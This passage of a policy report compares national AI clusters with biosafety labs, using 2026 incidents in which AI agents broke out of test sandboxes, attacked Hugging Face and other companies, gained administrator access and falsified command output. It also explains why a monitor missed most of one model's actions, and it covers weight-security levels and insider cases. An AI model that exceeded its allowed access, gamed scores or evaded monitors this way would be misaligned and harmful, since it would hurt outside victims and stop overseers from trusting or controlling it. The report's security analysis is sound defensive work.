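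The test's design made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to score. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the shared notes and 700 had joined the attack. The groups published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

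### One testing company and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organizations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, an Israeli security company that several developers hire. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The tests were meant to run on a simulated network, and Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access. It did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

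In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model entered a third organization's systems and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

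Two of the three victims had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. Its first search had missed some runs, and staff found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, while preparing files for METR in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no other case as severe.

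Meta and Google also used Irregular. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a break-in and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Kerns (2026) noted in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving any information. OpenAI also had a case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face one.

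In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) dates the break-ins at Irregular to May and the company's warnings to developers to late July. Anthropic dates some of its own cases earlier.

| Case | Break-in | Developer learned | Developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own sandbox | July | July 20 | July 21 |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | May | Late July | Early August |
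| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September 9 |
| Meta | May | Late July | August 5 |
| Google | May | Late July | September 18 |

Most of these break-ins went unnoticed for two months or more, and the oldest for about seven months. Google then took the longest to tell the public. It had judged that the break-ins did not require disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

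Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to a human oversight. Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company name isn't in use, but they missed a little-known real domain, and internet access was on. Irregular says all the public disclosures stem from one issue in a single test scenario, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios. In all the cases, the developers believed the internet connection was closed when it was open.

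This was a common-cause failure, in which four developers trusted that a supplier's environment was sealed, much as the recipients of the Defense Department's live anthrax had trusted that the samples were dead. A country that sets up a new AI developer could have the same kind of failure if it hires the same testers. Building its own test environments would avoid those testers' mistakes, but the country would then have to find the flaws in its own environments.

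### Reckless models or bad isolation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. By September, it had concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

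The change was based on experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the systems were real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

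Critics blame the people who ran the tests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, object to press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from those who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions and that no one had reliably enforced any boundaries. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, also sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker. Experts cited in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* thought that monitoring could have detected the open connection at Irregular in time to stop the tests.

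The critics are right that poor isolation let the models out at Irregular. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. But the critics' account fits OpenAI's sandbox less well. OpenAI had closed and tested that sandbox, and the task did not call for attacking another company. Some agents recognized the attack as wrong and refused to join. Poor isolation also can't explain why models with the same open connection behaved differently. By Google's account, Gemini stopped each time it determined that a target was real, while Opus 4.7 kept going.

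National clusters add to the risk of poor isolation when they lead new organizations to test dangerous models, because each operator has to isolate its own tests and could get it wrong. Recklessness is a trait of the model itself, so every copy has it, however careful the operator is.

### Failures without a denominator

Nobody knows how many tests of this kind the industry ran, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from the similar failures that four rich developers had within months. The available figures are partial. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts its own figure at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of these events, quotes a far higher figure from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test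 attempts, or about one for every six attempts.

The British figure is more than 3,000 times Anthropic's, mostly because the two measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, used only two challenges, and counted attempted attacks, all of which apparently failed. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total number of runs probably includes many that never had an open connection.

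The number of independent failures is uncertain. Four developers and a government institute reported incidents, but there may have been only three causes: a flaw in OpenAI's package store, a bad setup at Irregular and a deliberate choice in Britain. The count also depends on who searches for incidents. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorized edits by OpenAI agents when it searched for them. METR has a list of 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but the list includes faked results as well as breakouts, and calculating a rate would also require the number of tests.

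The companies' money and experience did not prevent these failures, just as experience did not protect CDC or Pirbright. However, these companies probably test more dangerous models than anyone else and have searched their records harder.

The accidents happened where organizations ran very capable models with reduced safeguards, so the number of data centers is also a poor measure of this risk. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. A national cluster that only serves another company's finished model, with its safeguards, should therefore add little risk. A new developer adds more because it has to run tests with reduced safeguards itself. A cluster that runs open-weight models also adds more if its operator leaves out the safeguards.

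### Laboratories and clusters compared

Accidents and thefts at an AI cluster release different things, whereas at a laboratory both can release a live germ. During the 2026 accidents, the models' actions reached other companies over the network, but no developer reported that its weights had left its control. Even a reliable estimate of the accident rate would therefore be a poor guide to the chance of weight theft. The two risks share some defenses. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Both steps make it harder for a model to get out and for a thief to take it.

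Stolen weights need chips to run, while a germ multiplies in each new host without anyone's help, so the fear that a single small leak could grow into an outbreak does not apply directly to weights. But more clusters also mean more places where stolen weights could run, so new sites can add to the danger even if nothing is stolen from them.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, describes another kind of spread that requires no theft. OpenAI's agents left instructions in the package store that changed what other agents did. Green argues that personal agents could affect one another in the same way through email or shared documents, much as a computer worm spreads between machines. OpenAI could stop its agents because it owned all of them, but nobody could do that for agents belonging to thousands of different owners.

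A developer can withdraw a model that misbehaves while running on the developer's own chips. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it. Some effects outlast the shutdown, such as victims having to change their passwords, but the model is no longer running. Containing an escaped germ is harder, though health authorities can still end an outbreak by isolating the people or animals that carry it.

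Stolen weights are worse than either, because the thief can make perfect copies and hide them anywhere. They lose some of their value as it gets cheaper for others to train an equally capable model, but the stolen model keeps all the abilities it had when it was taken.

American laboratories that hold select agents must report every release and admit federal inspectors. In the 2026 cases, the companies largely set the terms. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research limited them to studying the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack, and almost all the data they analyzed came from July 7 to 13. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the breach and OpenAI's planned fixes. The groups took no payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but they could not choose what to examine. Anthropic later gave METR wider access for an initial eight weeks. METR wants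 independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. GAO complained that CDC helped to oversee its own laboratories, and that complaint applies more strongly here because the developers had even more control over the inquiry.

Inspectors of AI systems would have one large advantage, though, because they could review records of what the systems did. Anthropic could reread hundreds of millions of transcripts months later, whereas nobody could replay the experiment at Texas A&M to see how the researcher caught *Brucella*. The records have weaknesses, however. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately falsified some of the command output in more than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, although the cases the investigators saw were easy to notice. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, tested on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of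 the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Even so, an inspector can learn far more from logs than from a count of vials, provided that somebody outside the company can read them.

A laboratory insider can take a sample so small that nobody notices it is gone, as the flask at Fort Detrick showed, but then needs the skill to grow the germ and spread it. Someone stealing model weights has to take the whole file, and network monitoring has a fair chance of detecting such a large transfer. But the stolen copy is ready to run on any suitable set of chips.

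An insider with enough access to a cluster could misuse a model without stealing it, by switching off its safeguards and running it on the cluster's own chips, possibly from another country. A model can also gain an insider's level of access. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Personnel screening doesn't protect against models, but limits on what each account can reach apply to both models and people. Anthropic's cuts in standing access covered both automated and human accounts.

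## Protecting model weights at one data center

Limiting what each account can reach is one of many protections for model weights. The standard list is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies. It describes how someone might steal weights, how capable different attackers are, and what it would take to stop each kind. Because the work dates from mid-2024, when AI agents could do much less hacking than they can now, its judgments about what particular attackers can do are more out of date than its framework.

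### Routes and attackers

RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, taking over real logins, breaking the system that checks logins, and going around the main defenses. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems of some kind.

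A thief needs only one route that works, so a developer can't make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. RAND gives the example of an extra copy of the weights with weaker protection, which a thief can take however well the original is protected. A national cluster that serves a foreign developer's model holds such a copy.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines each security level as the protection needed against one class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

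| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Two-step logins, access logs, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, an interface that resists copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions | 2 |
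| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on outgoing data, audited hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted hardware makers | 8 |

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through two is 9%, through four about 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. These invented figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off three of them, those three are closer to a single layer, and the site is vulnerable to the same kind of common-cause failure that cut both power supplies at CDC.

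RAND's security levels address insiders only from SL3 up. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a site at SL2, which can be well defended against outsiders but have little protection against its own staff. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A restricted interface narrows this disagreement because it lets engineers run and test a model without being able to copy the weights.

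The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures listed for those levels are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough. RAND offered its lists as guidance for security teams, not as a formal standard, so a site that follows one does not receive a certification.

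### File size as a defense

The size of a weights file gives it some protection, because nobody can memorize it and moving it takes time. At one megabit per second, sending a one-terabyte file out of a building takes about 93 days. This is why SL4 includes hardware that caps how fast data can leave.

The cap works less well at a site that serves users, because the site must also send out its answers. If a site produces a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, a thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about 290 days to move a terabyte. A thief who controlled all of the traffic would need less than three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful at little cost, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal use. Each side may be right about a different kind of site, since a training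 site can operate under a much tighter limit than a busy inference site.

### When someone else runs the site

A developer that copies its weights to a partner's cluster can still encrypt them, install its own restricted interface and monitor the logs remotely. Other protections depend on whoever controls the building, the hardware, the staff and the choice of tenants.

The data center's operator decides who guards the doors and how often to search the halls for hidden devices. RAND expects such searches from SL3 upward. A developer can write these duties into a contract, as agreements for AI campuses in the Gulf do, but the operator's staff carry them out. The host government is a harder problem, because no contract with the operator can stop it from sending in soldiers. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder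 to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power within their own borders.

A capable government can offer things that a private landlord can't, such as intelligence about threats and a tested way of vetting staff. RAND thinks companies will probably need this kind of help to reach SL5. A well-run national cluster could therefore be better protected against third countries and criminals than a commercial one, while still being exposed to its host government.

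Hardware is difficult to secure after a data center is built. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, warns that an attacker could plant a back door in cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. Some security features are cheaper to build in from the start, and others are only possible then. A developer that moves into a finished building therefore inherits whatever hardware the owner bought, which may not meet SL4's requirement for hardware audits or SL5's tight restrictions on who may make the hardware.

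*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes the risks posed by staff and other tenants in shared data centers. More than 90% of public data centers, with about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, rent space to several companies at once. Short-term local contractors often swap the servers, and a contractor or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a part. Landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. Because space is scarce, American and Chinese companies in Southeast Asia compete for the same buildings, and tenants accept whatever space is available.

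Shah and Feldman describe no case in which a neighbor stole weights this way. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model tends to fill its own building, so the warning applies mainly to smaller inference sites. But those are the sites a developer would add to serve more countries.

A January 2025 US rule would have limited where companies could store weights abroad and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman call the rule effectively dead. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. There is therefore no accepted way for a government that wants to host a frontier model to prove that its site is safe, or for a developer to compare two offers.

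IAPS concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and that those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. The first claim is better supported than the second. Location is a proxy for factors such as the host's laws, its staff and its distance from the developer's security team, and some countries outside the West will do better on these than some Western ones.

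### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in a cable, but not while the model is running, because the chips need the decrypted weights to calculate. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are still far too slow for a frontier model.

Confidential computing could, in principle, let a developer use a cluster without trusting its administrators. The processor sets aside a closed region that the machine's owner and other software can't read, and it decrypts the weights only there. Before sending the decryption key, the developer asks the processor for an attestation, a statement of what software is running, signed with a secret built into the chip. If the operator has changed the software, the check fails, the developer keeps the key, and the operator has only the encrypted weights.

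RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the most promising next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Two years later, much of the work remains. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. A tamper-proof hardware module, which would hold weights the way a bank card holds its secret key, ranked eighth and still has to be designed. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and would gain from some of the other recommendations, such as more audits. It does not list either hardware item among those that match Irregular's services.

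Confidential computing is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from machines with up-to-date Intel and AMD processors, including keys that sign attestations. Someone with one of these signing keys can convince a developer that the protection is on when it is off, and the researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's version for AI chips. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for confidential computing.

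A second physical method is to infer a chip's secrets from the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off. IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and that outsiders can't easily check because the designs are secret.

Confidential computing is strongest against remote hackers and dishonest administrators. It is weakest against the owner of the building, who is the main concern for a developer that distrusts its host. The technique still makes theft harder, because one person can no longer simply copy the files in an afternoon. The host has to attack the hardware physically in a laboratory, keep the technicians quiet and avoid the developer's monitoring.

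### The levels that developers have reached

Little is publicly known about developers' actual security levels. In a May talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below this. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, and so has better access than most. But this is one person's impression, and no developer had published its own level.

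Developers have probably improved their security since then. Anthropic's 2026 security drive included several measures on RAND's list. However, the levels are defined by the attackers they stop, so an unchanged site can drop a level if attackers become more capable. SL3 should stop a criminal gang, so a site no longer meets it if AI agents give the gang some of the skills of an intelligence agency. In 2025, Thiergart gave the example of someone using OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system.

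SL5 was out of reach in 2024, according to RAND, and some of the work would take years. Thiergart's group aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by about mid-2028. According to the talk, the work also needed to happen within one or two years and had started about three years late. Both accounts describe the burden mainly as lost productivity rather than money. Developers employ many foreign engineers whom they can't replace, government security clearances take too long, and few researchers want to move to a data center in the desert. Thiergart considers it prohibitive to divide staff into sealed compartments, as secret government programs do, because it would slow research so much.

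SL5 is hard to apply to a backup site because it puts security well ahead of availability. RAND would keep weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers are using the model, and says that combining SL5 with such use requires hardware that nobody has developed. Thiergart lists as an open question whether inference can continue at SL5 at all. A government that wants a national cluster to keep hospitals and ministries supplied with AI in a crisis needs a site that can serve many users at short notice. It could store an encrypted spare copy offline at a high level of security and bring it into service only in an emergency. But the site would then take longer to start, and the copy would lose much of that protection during the emergency, when the danger is greatest.

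### Know-how leaves with people

A thief who can't reach the weights may still want to know how the developer produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design choices that make models better or cheaper. Such improvements have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so a rival that stole a year's worth could save about two-thirds of its computing bill.

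A cap on outgoing data can help protect weights, which fill a terabyte and sit on a few servers, but it does nothing to protect insights. An insight may be conveyed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, and it exists in documents, chat messages and employees' heads.

The study identifies 44 attack routes. The people consulted rated routes that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee might reveal too much at a conference or a party. The main defense is compartmentalization, which gives each person and system only part of the information. The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five for weights. The first two are close to good ordinary practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of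 information and a program against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 call for shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. These measures could require government help and years of preparation.

A developer doesn't need to aim for the same level on both scales. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights. But it can't protect its insights while neglecting its weights, because a stolen model reveals some of the techniques used to build it.

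How much a national cluster adds to the risk depends on what it does. A training site needs the training recipe, but an inference site doesn't. A new national developer adds the most risk because it needs experienced people, who are easiest to find at existing developers. Engineers who change jobs can legally use their skills, and they take their knowledge with them even if they take no documents. The spread of know-how therefore depends more on the number of developers and the movement of staff than on the number of buildings. Similarly, in American laboratories after 2001, the number of approved people was a better guide to risk than the number of rooms.

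### Known attempts

Few insider cases are public, and most involve documents and conversations. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google. The department alleged that he had moved AI trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. Thiergart says the material included more than 500 documents about chip design.

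The most recent case is an alleged bug at OpenAI. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on September 30 staff found a recording device plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was wrapped in toilet paper, its contents were encrypted, and it had been there for about two days. The room was often used for confidential discussions of research, product plans and dealings with government.

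Suspicion fell on Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He was not authorized to enter the room, which had no camera, but footage from nearby showed him close to it about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI alleges recorded him checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested him on October 9. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

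He pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). On November 24 a judge released him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defense argued prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, and that prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

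So the case may turn out not to be espionage. Whoever planted the device got a microphone into a room where OpenAI's leaders discussed their plans, though the company found it quickly. Recording office conversations threatens insights, and better security at a data center would not have prevented it.

Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems under the company's bug-bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In less than 12 hours, the agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chat messages about advanced models. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, covered the intrusion for the trade press, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives a fuller account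 based on The Washington Post.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had gained limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not touched weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break Anthropic's own software, so the full effort took longer than 12 hours, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the program's rules. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for The Washington Post, thought that the problem was significant and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

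The result fits RAND's scheme well. Anthropic had separated its weights from its business software, and the separation held against this attacker. Its research insights were less protected because staff discuss research in chat. The attacker also went through suppliers, and a cluster in another country adds more of them, from the vendor of the local operator's ticketing system to its maintenance firms.

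None of these cases involved the theft of weights. As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its systems. The nearest examples are leaks. By mid-2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked irreversibly. Meta and Mistral both had models leak from copies they had given to others. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and it was on the open internet within about a week. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee at an early customer had leaked one of the company's models.

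The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence against theft by vandals or activists than against theft by states. A vandal or activist would probably publish the weights, and people would know within hours, so it is reasonable to conclude that this has rarely happened. A state would run the model secretly. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this kind go undetected for years. Companies may also choose not to disclose the breaches they detect. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. IAPS adds that most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents.

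The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that no state has a copy of the weights. If each secret theft had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, three thefts would all still be secret about 73% of the time. The 10% is made up for illustration, but the real chance would have to be much higher for the lack of known thefts to be good evidence.

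## The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers

A thief can also reach a well-protected site through a weaker one that shares its users. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to move between academic supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and operators shut researchers out for between nine days and about a month. The break-ins spread even though the machines had different owners and funders, and often different hardware. These machines held scientific programs and data, not frontier models, but national AI clusters could be compromised in the same way if they share users.

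### One login, several machines

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes how researchers usually get access to supercomputers, from the viewpoint of the mathematician who led the University of Bath's response to the break-ins. They start on their university's own machine and move up to regional and national ones, and heavy users get accounts on as many as they can.

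Many users log in with SSH keys to avoid typing a password at every step. SSH (Secure Shell) is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. The user creates a pair of matching keys, copies the public key to every machine they want to enter, and keeps the private one. Anyone who has the private key can log in as that user on all of those machines. A passphrase can protect the private key, but SSH lets users leave it blank, and the remote machine's administrator can't check whether they did.

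The intruders first logged in as ordinary users with stolen accounts. They then used a software flaw to gain root privileges, meaning full control of the machine, which let them read private keys that other users had stored there. *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad* (Engström, 2020), a message to users of a Swedish supercomputer center, reports that they also recorded the credentials of people connecting onward to other systems. Each user's folder usually contains a list of the remote systems that user has visited, and sometimes instructions for reaching them. Together, the credentials and the list let the intruders find the next center and log in as a legitimate researcher.

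Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) describes two small programs that the intruders left behind. One, "fonts", ran commands with full privileges, and the other, "low", deleted traces from the logs. The intruders logged in with genuine keys, so they did not have to defeat the login systems.

### Closures in three countries and beyond

The attack may have begun months before anyone announced it. DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* reports that the operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, Germany, put the possible start at January 9. In Britain the closures began on May 11 with ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) credits the manufacturer, Cray, with spotting a trace of the attack that another site had warned it about. According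 to Davenport, the warning went from the Jülich center in Germany to Cray's German office, then to its British office, and then to Edinburgh. Links between sites can therefore spread warnings too, and in this case the shared supplier spread them better than the centers did.

The Swiss national center, CSCS, shut its systems on May 14 (CSCS 2020). KIT, the technical university in Karlsruhe, took two machines offline (KIT 2020). The Leibniz center in Munich (LRZ) had not reopened its machine by June 1, according to its *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020).

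| Machine | Location | Closed to users in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER | Edinburgh | May 11 to May 21 |
| Balena | Bath | May 13 to May 22 |
| CSCS systems | Switzerland | May 14 to about May 27 |
| SuperMUC-NG | Munich | Mid-May to early June or later |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0 | Karlsruhe | Mid-May to mid-June |

The table is incomplete. WeLiveSecurity (2020) cites a report that the attacks may have hit as many as nine German supercomputers.

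At Bath, the first warning arrived late on May 11 with an unremarkable subject line, and the spam filter caught later messages about the incident. Staff cut outgoing connections the next evening and concluded the following afternoon that someone had broken in. They normally updated the machine only once a year, because all jobs had to finish first and some could run for a week. They reopened it on May 22, still not knowing which flaw the intruders had used.

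Some centers closed without finding an intruder. Engström's center in Sweden blocked logins while details were scarce. Isambard, a British regional machine, went offline although its staff had no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). In Belgium, VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that the center would cancel every user's keys, though its checks had found nothing abnormal. The Göttingen center in Germany checked its systems, found no traces of a break-in and stayed open, according to GWDG's *Information*. An attack on some sites can therefore lead others to shut down as a precaution, making them unavailable as backups.

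Most of these closures blocked access but did not stop the machines. SuperMUC-NG kept running jobs, though nobody could collect the results, and CSCS kept calculating Switzerland's weather forecasts. Blocking access would disrupt an AI service more, because its users need to reach the model to use it.

### An attack without a known culprit

On May 15 the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centers, published details of two incidents that might or might not be related. The team said a malicious group was targeting academic data centers to mine cryptocurrency on their processors. The intruders used stolen SSH credentials to move between victims, and used some machines for mining and others to relay traffic, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the notice. In one case the mining ran only at night, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised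 by hackers*. The logins came from a Polish university and two networks in China. Those networks were themselves compromised, so their location is weak evidence of who was behind the attack.

Several victims doubted the mining explanation. The University of Edinburgh called it incorrect for ARCHER, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects that mining was camouflage. The Leibniz center's director said there was no proof of mining, theft of Covid research or Chinese involvement. EGI and Edinburgh may both be right, because Cado Security links the mining to the first of EGI's two incidents and the British attacks to the second.

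Bavarian prosecutors and police opened an investigation, but more than six years later, Davenport writes that people without access to classified information still don't know what the hack was. The Swiss government's cybersecurity center also said the attackers' aim was unknown. It said EGI's notice helped many centers around the world find the intruders and remove them.

Davenport told the university's leadership on May 19 that there was no evidence either way about whether the intruders had taken anything. A developer with model weights on such a machine would not know whether the intruders had copied them. Intruders with full control of a machine can delete its logs, but they don't automatically control the network equipment that measures traffic leaving the building. The Leibniz center was relying on that equipment when it said it would have noticed a large transfer.

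The repairs made stolen keys less useful without cutting the centers off from one another. ARCHER began requiring both a password and a key. Karlsruhe added one-time codes and restricted each key used for automated logins to a single approved command. British supercomputer staff had worried that a second login step might delay research, but also noted that American centers already used it widely.

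### Links between AI clusters

The European centers shared users and basic software, and they trusted each other's researchers. Customers of an AI service have less access than those researchers had, because they send requests through an interface and normally can't run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights. A site that only serves a model is therefore less open to this kind of attack than a national cluster that rents time to universities and start-ups. The risk is greater if that cluster also holds a foreign developer's model.

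The closest equivalent to a stolen SSH key is the login of a developer's engineer who installs and updates the model at every site. A cloud company's administrator may have similar access in several countries, and a contractor may maintain servers for several owners. For example, four developers relied on environments from the same contractor, the testing company Irregular, when their models got out in 2026.

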